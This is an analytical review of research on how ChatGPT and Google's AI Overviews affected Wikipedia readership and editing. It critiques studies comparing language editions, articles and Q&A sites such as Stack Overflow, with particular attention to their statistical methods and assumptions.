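# Research on ChatGPT's effects on Wikipedia traffic, editing and participation

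## Why ChatGPT might draw people away from Wikipedia, and how that is measured

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. It has more than 300 language editions, each with its own articles and editors, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts them all. The site carries no advertising and, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes, depends on public donations and largely volunteer labour. AI companies use its text to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, can answer many of the questions that people used to look up on Wikipedia. Researchers have since tried to work out whether Wikipedia has lost readers, editors or both as a result.

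### How readers reach an article

Most visits to Wikipedia start from a search engine. *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) analyzed four weeks of the English edition's server logs from March 2021, about 6.5 billion page loads after filtering out bots. About 4 billion of these were arrivals from outside the site, of which 77.5% came from search engines and under 2% from social media and all other websites combined. Most of the rest had no recorded origin, a category that includes bookmarks, browser history and links from apps.

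Readers usually reach Wikipedia articles through a search engine, and AI can prevent those visits in two ways. Someone may ask ChatGPT instead of searching, or the search engine may show an answer above its links, as Google does with AI Overviews, which it began testing in the United States in March 2024. Search engines were already costing Wikipedia visits in this second way before generative AI. *Navigating Knowledge* (Piccardi and West, 2025) describes a trade-off in which Wikipedia's text improves Google's results, but the fact boxes built from that text can answer a reader's question before they click. Some researchers call this the "paradox of re-use". Chatbots take it further because they can restate what they learned from Wikipedia in reply to almost any wording of a question, often without a link. Data from 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of the effect of ChatGPT alone, because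 from March 2024 onwards AI Overviews could also reduce visits.

Lost visits matter because Wikipedia's editors and donors come from its readers. Some readers notice a mistake and fix it, and a few of them keep editing. Others donate when asked. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and individual donors.

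### Early predictions of decline

The Wikipedia editor Barkeep49 wrote an essay called "Death of Wikipedia", which King's College London, in *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers*, summarises as the idea that chatbots would supplant Wikipedia as the main source of information online. King's dates the idea to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In July 2023 the New York Times quoted Barkeep49 as saying he could imagine three fine years and then, "in Year 4 or 5, things drop off a cliff". Bayer, in *ChatGPT did not kill Wikipedia, but might have reduced its growth*, points out that this is not necessarily a prediction of the immediate, lasting drop that early studies looked for. Counting from the interview, year four began only in July 2026, so a study with data up to 2023 or 2024 cannot refute the prediction.

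Other volunteers had the same worry at Wikimania 2023, their conference in Singapore, according to a researcher's recollections published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Many people there expected chatbots to fill articles with errors and puffery, but the main concern was why anyone would visit Wikipedia if a chatbot could supply everything they wanted.

In *Death by AI*, Wagner and Jiang (2025) focus on Wikipedia's volunteers rather than its readers. They argue that contributors act from "selfish altruism", giving their work away but wanting it to matter. If AI seems able to do the job, contributors will feel less needed and see more competition, so they will write less. Wikipedia will then rely on AI to fill the gap, which gives the remaining volunteers even less reason to write. Wagner and Jiang also describe a second loop, in which new contributors come from Wikipedia's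 readership, so the supply dries up when chatbots come between Wikipedia and its readers. They conclude that the content will inevitably become outdated.

"Inevitably" is a strong word for an argument without an estimate. The link from reading to editing may also be too weak to support the argument. Piccardi and West review studies that found no increase in edits to articles when links on other platforms brought them extra readers. But a short burst of curious visitors is a poor proxy for regular readership over a decade, during which some readers start editing.

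*An endangered species* (Vetter, Jiang and McDowell, 2025) is concerned with fairness and credit as much as numbers. It draws on interviews with experts about the relationship between Wikipedia and language models. It was unclear what part Wikipedia plays in training the models, and the interviews raised ethical questions about where training data comes from and whose labour produced it. The argument is that if companies take the volunteers' work without making its role visible, the arrangement that keeps the encyclopedia going becomes harder to sustain. Interviews can identify a mechanism that traffic data would not suggest, but they cannot show that it has operated. Neither can Barkeep49's essay or Wagner and Jiang's argument, because none of the three measures an effect.

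### What the four common measures count

Studies of Wikipedia mostly rely on four numbers, two for reading and two for editing.

A *pageview* is one recorded request for a page. The Foundation labels each as human or automated, an important distinction because crawlers and other bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Some bots look human, and the Foundation has had to reclassify traffic after finding them. Bots had already caused a false alarm in 2015, when an outside firm's figures seemed to show Wikipedia losing a huge amount of traffic and Google was suspected of causing it. Business Insider's *Yes, Wikipedia has suffered a huge decline in traffic* attributed part of the fall to the site's move to encrypted connections, which shut out bots that had been creating fake pageviews. Even an accurate count of human pageviews leaves out people who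 learn from Wikipedia's text elsewhere, such as in a chatbot's answer.

*Unique devices* is the Foundation's estimate of how many devices visited a site. It is used as a stand-in for the number of visitors, although it counts a person with a phone and a laptop twice and a family sharing a tablet once. It also doesn't measure how often people use the site. If every reader kept coming but looked up half as much, pageviews would halve while unique devices would barely change.

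*Edits* are saved changes to pages. A corrected comma and a new 3,000-word article each count as one, and bot edits count too unless the researcher removes them. *Editors* are accounts that made a minimum number of edits in a period, so this count doesn't reflect how much each one did. The two can move in opposite directions, so looking only at edits can hide a decline in participation. The Signpost (2026), the volunteers' newspaper, reported that new registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose 37%. The fall in registrations is weak evidence about ChatGPT, though, because the comparison starts six years before its release.

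The detailed server logs that Piccardi and colleagues used are deleted after 90 days, so nobody can now follow individual readers from before ChatGPT's release to after it. Outside researchers work mainly with public totals.

### Difference-in-differences

Comparing totals from before and after November 2022 can be badly misleading if something else changed around the same time. For example, *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a board where programmers ask about the cryptocurrency network Ethereum fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. Questions had already dropped 64% during the cryptocurrency slump of 2018–2020, and another slump began in 2022, so the totals alone cannot separate its effect from that of AI assistants.

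The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group exposed to ChatGPT and subtracts the change in a group that is less exposed, the control group. An invented example shows the arithmetic:

| | Daily pageviews before | Daily pageviews after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles ChatGPT can replace | 1,000 | 880 | −120 |
| Articles it cannot replace | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
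| Difference | | | −70 |

The control articles lost 50 views for reasons unrelated to chatbots, perhaps a quiet news season. Without ChatGPT, the exposed articles would presumably have lost about 50 as well. Subtracting those 50 from their actual loss leaves 70 views, or 7% of the starting level, attributed to ChatGPT.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed alike without ChatGPT, which is called *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. If the exposed articles had been losing 70 more views a year than the others since 2018, the table would look the same, but the true effect would be zero. Researchers therefore check whether the groups changed alike in earlier years, or repeat the calculation with a pretend launch date, which should show no effect.

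The method can also underestimate the loss if ChatGPT draws readers away from the control articles. If ChatGPT caused 20 of the control articles' 50 lost views, the ordinary decline was only 30, and the exposed articles actually lost 90 views to ChatGPT.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit

The study that most shaped expectations was of Stack Overflow, which is also written by volunteers and where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites. Two were mathematics boards, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The other two were programming boards in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT. The data covered the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's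 release and the 25 weeks after.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a regression that explains the logarithm of a site's weekly posts by a fixed level for each site, a fixed level for each week, and an extra term for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release. The extra term was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, posting on Stack Overflow over the six months averaged about 15% less than expected from the comparison sites. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT and settled at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The published version's headline figure is this 25% gap at the end of the period, not the average. The researchers regard their estimate as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through workarounds. They chose not to extend it beyond May 2023 because better models had spread to both countries and had improved at mathematics, so the comparison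 sites could no longer serve as a control.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also looked at reading. They estimated what Stack Overflow's traffic would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had tracked Stack Overflow's before the release. By March 2023 Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than estimated, roughly 12% of its earlier traffic. The number of questions fell as well. On Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion groups, they found no decline in groups about the same programming subjects. Their explanation is that people go to Reddit partly for the company, which a chatbot does not replace as easily.

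The two teams disagree about who left, which matters for a site that worries about recruiting volunteers. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, posting fell by only about 8% among first-time posters, but by more than a fifth among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of posting accounts rose, which suggests that the decline was mainly among newcomers.

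A later test on Reddit shows how much the choice of control group matters. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice groups, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby groups over the same months. Posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby groups, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. Posts in groups devoted to idle curiosity, where strangers explain things for fun, fell by 18.3%. But when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the calculation at 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed, they found that these groups had already been losing about 18% a year, so the fall is not good evidence of an effect of ChatGPT. The 3.4% bound also deserves some caution, because the advice groups showed apparent falls of up to 12% at individual pretend dates.

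Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift of this size could account for the published estimates, including Stack Overflow's. That goes too far for Stack Overflow, where weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year for years and then fell by around 20,000 in six months. Slow drift does not usually cause so sudden a drop. They also object that the comparison sites cannot rule out a problem specific to Stack Overflow, which is harder to answer.

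It is unclear how much of this carries over to an encyclopedia. On Stack Overflow, a question is itself a contribution, so the site immediately loses one when a programmer asks ChatGPT instead. A reader who looks up the date of a battle on Wikipedia adds no text. Losing such readers would reduce the number of editors only later, because fewer people would start editing or because editors would feel that nobody was reading their work. Editors also work together and argue with each other, which should offer some protection if Burtch and colleagues are right that social contact keeps people participating.

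Reading may be more exposed to competition from ChatGPT. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted Stack Overflow questions by difficulty and found that basic ones fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of material. Much of what people look up in an encyclopedia is also simple and well covered, and chatbots can answer it partly because of Wikipedia's own articles.

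## Studies that compare language editions

ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews became available in some countries before others, so researchers can compare readers who had them with readers who did not. Much of the public data on Wikipedia gives the language of an article but not the country of its readers, so researchers have used language as a stand-in for country. One such study covers ChatGPT's effects on reading and editing, and another covers the effects of AI Overviews on reading only.

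### Twelve editions before and after ChatGPT

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compares six editions whose readers could mostly use ChatGPT with six whose readers mostly could not. The first six were Arabic, English, Italian, Swahili, Swedish and Urdu, a mix of large and small editions. The other six were Amharic, Farsi, Russian, Tigrinya, Uzbek and Vietnamese, whose speakers live mainly in countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. The data run from 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2024, which includes about 13 months after ChatGPT's release.

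For each edition and each of the four measures, they fitted this regression:

y = α + β₁·launch + β₂·d + β₃·w + β₄·t + ε

Here y is the amount of activity, on a nearly logarithmic scale so that very large and very small editions can be shown on the same chart, and α is the edition's usual level. The variable *launch* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The next two terms adjust for the day of the week and the week of the year, t counts days to capture steady growth or decline, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is β₁. A value of 0.10 means that activity after the release was about 10.5% higher than the other terms predict.

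| Edition | Pageviews | Unique devices | Edits | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT available** | | | | |
| Arabic | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| English | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Italian | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| Swahili | −0.089 | −0.143 | −0.102 | 0.156 |
| Swedish | 0.097 | 0.067 | −0.002 | 0.046 |
| Urdu | 0.082 | 0.061 | −0.246 | −0.070 |
| **ChatGPT mostly unavailable** | | | | |
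| Amharic | 0.143 | 0.294 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Farsi | 0.265 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.141 |
| Russian | −0.058 | −0.099 | −0.056 | −0.004 |
| Tigrinya | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| Uzbek | 0.183 | 0.078 | −1.247 | −0.637 |
| Vietnamese | 0.188 | 0.158 | −0.114 | −0.040 |

The pageview coefficient is positive in ten of the twelve editions. Reeves and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had caused no significant drop in reading or editing. They also noticed that pageviews generally rose more where ChatGPT was unavailable, and suggested that ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth elsewhere.

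The preprint's text does not always match its tables. According to the text, Swedish had the smallest rise in pageviews among the editions with ChatGPT, at 10.2%, but the coefficients for English and Urdu work out at 7.5% and 8.5%. Tigrinya is described as having too little data on unique devices to include, yet the table has a figure for it. Its coefficients for edits and pageviews are identical to four decimal places, which appears to be a copying error. These discrepancies do not overturn the main finding, but the error about English makes the rise in the largest edition look bigger than it was.

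### Did reading grow more slowly where people had ChatGPT?

Reeves and colleagues do not quantify the gap between the two groups. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only their coefficients.

The average pageview coefficient is 0.078 for the editions with ChatGPT and 0.140 for those without. The gap of 0.062 would mean that ChatGPT reduced pageviews by about 6%. But the coefficients vary widely within each group, from −0.089 to 0.168 in one and from −0.058 to 0.265 in the other. With six editions in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.057, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 17% to a gain of about 7%.

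The data cannot show whether ChatGPT slowed Wikipedia's growth. They are evidence against a loss as large as the 25% gap that emerged on Stack Overflow, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Removing a single edition can change the gap considerably. It shrinks from 0.062 to 0.029 without Swahili, whose pageviews were few and erratic, and grows to 0.102 without Russian. The simple average also gives Tigrinya as much weight as English, which has far more readers. Weighting by readership would not help much, because the first group's average would then depend almost entirely on the English edition.

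The difference in editing is smaller. The average coefficient for the number of editors is 0.060 for languages with access to ChatGPT and 0.049 for those without, excluding Uzbek, which had an extreme fall. Reeves and colleagues suggest that editing may have held up because it is more social than reading, the explanation Burtch and colleagues gave for Reddit.

However, a modest fall in editing could easily have gone undetected. For the English edition, the published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 21% rise in edits, and from a 3% fall to a 13% rise in editors. These ranges are evidence against a sudden collapse in volunteering, but both include a loss of a few percent a year, which would matter to Wikipedia.

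### What the language of an edition leaves out

The language of a Wikipedia edition only roughly indicates whether its readers had access to ChatGPT. Some people in Russia and Iran used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, and some readers of the Farsi and Vietnamese editions lived in countries where it was available. Eritrea, Ethiopia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam gained official access in November 2023, before the data end. Readers of the Swahili and Urdu editions had access, but ChatGPT worked much less well in their languages than in English. All of this makes the groups more alike than they would be if language matched access exactly, which would tend to hide an effect of ChatGPT.

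Differences between the countries are a worse problem because they could bias the result in either direction. An election, a war or an internet shutdown can change how much people read, and Reeves and colleagues did not adjust for national events. They also did not repeat the calculation with fake launch dates, which would have shown how often two groups like these diverge by 6% without a ChatGPT launch. Because the editions vary so much, such gaps may well be common.

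Totals for whole editions can also hide losses on particular kinds of article, which is why later researchers compared articles within one edition instead.

### Bayer's criticisms

Bayer, who reviewed the preprint in June 2024, objected mainly to its treatment of long-term trends. Readership might have been rising or falling throughout the three years for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the hundreds of millions of people who come online each year. He wrote that the regression had "no slope term" to capture such steady growth or decline. He contrasted the study with a 2019 paper by Foundation researchers, which forecast what traffic would have been without an event and compared that with actual traffic.

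The preprint's third version does include a trend term, the β₄·t in the formula above. But the percentages that Bayer quoted for six of the editions are unchanged in that version. Adding a trend to the regression would almost certainly have changed them, so either the term was in the model all along or it is only in the printed formula.

The study's simpler tests suggest that the model included a trend. Before running the regression, Reeves and colleagues directly compared activity before and after the release and found that Swedish pageviews had fallen significantly, but the regression gives a 10% rise. The results for the number of Farsi editors contradict each other in the same way. A downward trend in the model would explain this, because β₁ would then measure how far activity was above the trend line, which can be positive even when activity falls.

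If that is right, Bayer was wrong about the missing term, but his worry was justified. The positive coefficients would show only that readership after ChatGPT's release was above a straight line drawn through three years of data. They would not support the claim in the preprint's abstract that reading increased. If readership had dropped quickly in 2021 and then levelled off, the line would have kept dropping, and ChatGPT's release would have appeared to increase readership.

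Bayer also pointed out that the researchers had not shared their data or code. The underlying traffic figures are public, so anyone can attempt a similar study, but without the code nobody can settle the question about the trend or trace the errors in the tables.

His remaining concern was bots. The Foundation's pageview service includes automated traffic unless the user excludes it, and the preprint describes an attempt to exclude bots only for edits. Unique devices offer only a partial check, because some bots may count as devices too. Their average coefficient is 0.053 with ChatGPT and 0.121 without. This gap is very close to the one for pageviews, so bot views probably did not create the pageview gap.

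Reeves and colleagues do not seem to have answered the review directly. In October 2025 King's College London, where they work, announced the study's publication in *ACM Collective Intelligence* and said the team hoped to use feedback from Wikipedia's community to build a public monitoring tool with "more rigorous analytical methods". The college also said there had been no sign of reduced usage since 2022, but the preprint can't support that claim beyond the start of 2024, when its data end.

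### AI Overviews and visits from search engines

Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States on 15 May 2024 and began adding them in the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to estimate the effect of AI Overviews on Wikipedia.

The study compared English articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects. These editions are a much closer match than English and Tigrinya, and they provide far more data, with 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs. The study counted monthly visits to each article from search engines, rather than all pageviews, between December 2023 and December 2024. It included only articles with at least ten such visits in both languages in every month before the launch.

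Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and by 4.82% relative to the French edition. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. The loss of pageviews could be larger, because readers who don't arrive from Google also don't click through to a second article. The estimate covers only search visits in 2024, so it can't be compared with the Wikimedia Foundation's later figure of an 8% fall in human pageviews.

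### Why an estimate of 15% became 5%

An April 2026 version of the paper gave a much larger headline figure, about 15% fewer daily views of English articles. By September, when *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reported on the study, the figure was about 5% of search referrals. The two versions count different things, but the figure changed mainly because of a choice about how to calculate it.

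The later version's averages show how much that choice matters:

| Search visits per article per month | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222.1 | 3,559.1 | −663.0 | −15.7% |
| German | 624.5 | 556.8 | −67.7 | −10.8% |

Subtracting the German edition's loss of visits from the English edition's leaves a loss of 595 visits per article, or 14.1% of the English starting level. This assumes that without AI Overviews an English article would have lost the same 68 visits a month as its German counterpart. But English articles started with nearly seven times as many visits. If a quiet summer reduces visits to the German edition by a tenth, it will probably reduce visits to the English edition by about a tenth too, which is several hundred visits per article.

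Comparing proportions avoids the problem. English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits, and German articles kept 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.945, a loss of 5.45% for English articles relative to German ones.

That is exactly the published estimate, although Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reached it with a statistical model. In the model, the expected number of visits to article *i* in language *l* and month *m* is

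exp(α + δ + β·English·Post)

where α is a fixed level for each article in each language, δ is a fixed level for each month, and the last term applies only to English articles from May 2024 onwards. Because everything is inside an exponential, each factor multiplies the number of visits instead of adding to it. The estimate of β against German is −0.0561, and e^−0.0561 is 0.945.

The April figures show the same pattern. English views had fallen by 16.6% and views in the pooled control editions by about 13.5%. Subtracting view counts gives a loss of about 15%, whereas comparing proportions gives 1 − 0.834/0.865, or about 4%. Even the original data therefore indicated a single-digit loss once each edition was measured against its own size, so the newer figure is preferable.

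### How large the effect is for readers who saw an AI Overview

The 5% loss is an average that includes many people who never saw an AI Overview. Only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, some traffic comes from other search engines, and Google shows AI Overviews for only a minority of searches. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, it would have been about 13% of their search visits. It was probably more spread out, since Google extended the feature to other countries before the end of 2024.

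This dilution may help explain why the figure is so far below the 40% cut in clicks to publishers that Agarwal and Sen found. Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) describes their two-week field experiment with 1,000 users.

Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern. Its general defence, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*, is that total clicks from search to websites have stayed about the same from year to year, that a larger share of them are "quality clicks" from people who do not immediately go back, and that critical studies rely on flawed methods. But even if total clicks are steady, Wikipedia can lose visits while other sites gain them. The point about quality matters more for a shop than for an encyclopedia, where someone who checks a date and leaves after ten seconds has found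 what they came for.

### Doubts about the 5%

A stronger objection is that the data begin only five months before the launch. The study compares December to April with May to December, so it partly compares winter with summer. The model removes seasonal changes that the editions share, but not those that differ between them. If Americans' use of Wikipedia drops more over the summer holidays than Germans' does, some of that drop will look like an effect of AI Overviews. Data from 2023 would have shown whether use of the English edition usually falls relative to the others in those months.

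Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a pretend launch in March 2024 and found no significant effect, but the test ended in April, so it could not detect a summer pattern. They also asked how far the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became inconclusive. In the comparison with German, the loss remains distinguishable from zero as long as each month's drift is no more than 40% of the largest monthly drift before the launch. For French, the limit is 35%. They regard this as considerable robustness, since the drift could build up over eight months. Still, monthly drifts half as large as the largest one before the launch would make the result inconclusive.

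The estimate also depends on the control language. With Japanese articles as the control, the estimated loss is 16.5%, based on data only up to July 2024 because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August. English visits fell by 15.2%, about as much as in the other comparisons, but Japanese visits rose by 1.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the Japanese result as support for the direction of the effect and not its size, because the audiences differ more and the period is shorter. German and French are more sensible controls, though their agreement is only limited reassurance, since neighbouring countries with similar calendars could both differ from the United States in the same way.

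The 5% estimate also does not completely separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of ChatGPT. If Americans were taking up chatbots faster than Germans and French people were in 2024, chatbots caused part of the loss. The estimate also leaves out any traffic that ChatGPT took equally from all three editions. German and French articles lost about 11% of their search visits between the two periods, although ordinary search in Germany and France had no AI Overviews. The season may account for all of that drop, or ChatGPT may account for some of it, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

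## Studies that compare articles or individual users

Articles in one language edition share the same pool of readers, with the same access to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can replace some articles more easily than others. The best-known study that compares articles measured how replaceable each one was by having GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, write its own article on the same subject.

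### How the similarity study worked

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, started with the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each month from July 2015 to November 2023. This gave 20,775 different articles, since many made the list in more than one month. They kept the 2,206 created in January 2020 or later, about a tenth, and counted each one's monthly views and edits from December 2021 to November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release.

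They then gave each title to GPT-3.5 and asked for an encyclopedia article. A second OpenAI model converted both texts into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *a* and *b*:

score = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score near 1 means the two texts have much the same content. Articles above the median score count as "similar" and the rest as "dissimilar". The dissimilar articles are the control group, because ChatGPT should be a poor replacement for them.

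The main results use only an article's first six months. An article from March 2022, for example, contributes its figures up to September 2022 and then drops out. For each remaining article and month, the regression is

views = γ₁·similar + γ₂·post + β·(similar × post) + δ₁·length + θ + δ₂·t + ε

*Similar* is 1 for similar articles and 0 for the others, *post* is 1 from December 2022 onwards, θ is a separate level for each month in which articles first appeared, *t* counts months, and β is the difference-in-differences estimate. A second regression does the same for edits. Lyu and colleagues first capped the most extreme values so that a few very popular articles wouldn't dominate the results.

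| Articles up to six months old | Monthly views per article | Monthly edits per article |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | −29,013 | −6.9 |
| Standard error | 6,904 | 3.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | −42,500 to −15,500 | −14.2 to +0.4 |

The result for views is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the result for edits is not. Lyu and colleagues also repeated the regressions with age limits from 1 to 24 months. The estimate for views stayed negative and significant at every limit except one month, although it shrank as articles got older. The estimate for edits was close to zero beyond about ten months.

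### A relative loss of 29,013 views

The figure of 29,013 is the difference between the change in average monthly views of similar articles and the change for dissimilar ones, so it does not by itself show that similar articles lost readers. The estimate would be −29,000 if similar articles stayed at 100,000 views a month after ChatGPT's release while dissimilar ones rose from 80,000 to 109,000. It would also be −29,000 if similar articles fell from 100,000 to 71,000 while dissimilar ones stayed at 80,000.

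The study's charts look more like the first case. They show each group's monthly averages after removing the effects of article length, creation date and a common trend. The averages for similar articles barely changed. Views of dissimilar articles rose around the time of ChatGPT's release and overtook those of similar articles, and edits to dissimilar articles rose too. ChatGPT may still have reduced views of similar articles, if those views would otherwise have risen as well. But the study did not measure a fall in their readership, and because the charts leave out the common trend, they don't show whether actual views went up or down.

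The paper's abstract, by contrast, implies that both groups declined, since it says that similar articles "saw a greater decline in editing and viewership" than dissimilar ones. It also presents the declines in editing and viewing as equally well supported, although the body of the paper calls the evidence on edits "suggestive but not statistically significant". A summary from Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, is more careful about editing but reports a "noticeable drop in readership" for similar articles. It adds that overall Wikipedia traffic remains steady, which a study of 2,206 popular articles could not establish. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Is Stealing Wikipedia’s Readers* reported the result as "steady declines in readership" and described the affected articles as resembling ChatGPT's conversational style. But the similarity score compares what the texts are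 about, and the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to write like an encyclopedia.

### Did ChatGPT cause the gap?

Lyu and colleagues defend two assumptions. The first is that ChatGPT did not affect the dissimilar articles, which they consider reasonable because it could not reproduce their content well. They argue that even if it did affect them, the estimate still shows the extra effect on similar articles. The second assumption is that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. They support this with charts in which the groups moved alike during the year before the release. They also offer a plausible mechanism, which is that most people come to Wikipedia for quick facts that a chatbot can supply.

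The design has several problems that the paper does not discuss. The most serious is that it mostly compares different articles before and after ChatGPT's release. Because of the six-month age limit, only articles that first appeared between about June and November 2022 have data from both periods. The rest of the comparison is between new articles from 2022 and new articles from 2023. The regression adjusts for differences in overall popularity between each month's new articles, but not for changes in which kinds of new article are popular. If 2023 had bigger news stories than 2022, and GPT-3.5 wrote poorly about news, the estimate would be negative even if nobody had switched to ChatGPT.

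GPT-3.5 probably wrote poorly about news. Its training data ended in September 2021, and nearly all the articles in the six-month comparison appeared after that. Given the title of an article about a 2023 disaster, it would have had no information about the event. It would do much better with a new article about an actor who was already famous in 2020. A low score may therefore often mean that the article's subject was new.

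The dissimilar articles still have some value as a control group. The free version of ChatGPT could not tell people about recent events in 2023 either, so those articles probably kept their readers. But news readership depends heavily on what happens, so the parallel trends assumption requires that 2023's events would have drawn readers in line with 2022's, after removing changes shared with other new articles. One year of similar movement before the release is weak evidence for that.

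The results for older articles give Lyu and colleagues some support. With a 24-month limit, the regression gives the most weight to articles close to two years old. Most of these appeared before GPT-3.5's training data ended, so a low score is less likely to mean that the subject was too recent. The loss of views is smaller with this limit but still significant. However, the "before" figures come mostly from articles created around 2020 and the "after" figures from articles created around 2021, so the regression still compares different articles. The 24 regressions also share much of their data, so they aren't 24 separate confirmations.

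Another problem is that the sample includes only articles that reached the monthly top 1,000 at some point up to November 2023, and many of the newest ones did so after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT kept a new article from becoming popular enough, that article is missing, and the study will understate the loss. But an obscure article from late 2022 that suddenly became popular in 2023 is in the sample because its views rose. If such articles were mostly about news, the study will overstate the loss. The published figures do not show which bias is larger.

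The margin of error is probably too narrow as well. The confidence intervals in the paper's charts allow for some articles being more erratic than others, but they treat each month's figures for an article as independent, even though an article that is popular in March is likely to be popular in April. In the extreme case, where six months of figures for an article contain no more information than one month, the standard error would be about two and a half times as large, and the result for views would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

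The score depends more on matching the subject than on accuracy, so a text in which GPT-3.5 invented a film's plot could still score well. Readers who wanted the real plot would still need Wikipedia.

A more convincing test would track the same articles before and after ChatGPT's release. Lyu and colleagues had already identified more than 18,000 older articles they could have used. They could also have tested false launch dates, the check that discredited the apparent fall in Reddit's curiosity groups. The study is fairly good evidence that new, popular articles on subjects GPT-3.5 could write about did worse than other new, popular articles, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the reason.

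### Pageviews by subject

In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025; published in a journal in 2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues followed English articles in eight subject areas, including art, sport, biology and computer science, with between about 31,000 and 55,000 articles in each. Views in some of the scientific areas fell slightly in the second half of 2024. They also examined "featured" articles, which Wikipedia's editors have judged to be the best, in English, German, French and Spanish. Views of these articles also fell from 2024, most sharply in Spanish.

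The twelve-edition study of ChatGPT stopped at the start of 2024, so these later data could include losses that happened after it ended. But Huang and colleagues had no control group, and they say that the connection to language models is uncertain. AI Overviews arrived in English at about the same time as the English decline, but they are a less likely explanation for the German and French declines during 2024, since ordinary search in Germany and France did not have them yet. Chatbots could have caused those declines, but so could anything else that reduced reading in several languages at once.

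The same paper estimates that language models have influenced roughly 1% of the text in some subject areas, based on the spread of words they tend to use, such as "crucial" and "additionally". This estimate concerns how people write Wikipedia and is not evidence that anyone stopped reading or editing it.

### Editors

Studies of editors are rarer. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined the non-article pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss changes and argue about policy. They used article editing as the control group and tested whether activity on these pages changed relative to it after ChatGPT's release.

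On pages that set out policies and run projects, edits fell by 22% relative to article edits, and the number of editors fell by 12.9%. On the pages for discussing those policies, edits fell by 25% and the number of editors by 21.1%. Pages for discussing individual articles had 10.8% more edits but 8% fewer editors. The researchers describe these changes as an immediate shock. They used a second model to test whether month-to-month growth had changed, and found no lasting effect on edits or editor numbers for any kind of page.

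The "shock" may be part of a longer decline. In the first model, as printed, all page types share the same time trend, so the estimate compares the average gap between policy pages and articles before and after the release. That gap had been widening for years. The share of active editors who took part in policy discussions fell from 7% at its peak to 0.8% in June 2025. Such a long decline would produce a negative estimate even without ChatGPT. The same problem affects the result for newcomers, whose numbers on article discussion pages rose by 43.5% relative to articles. That increase began in early 2022, months before the release.

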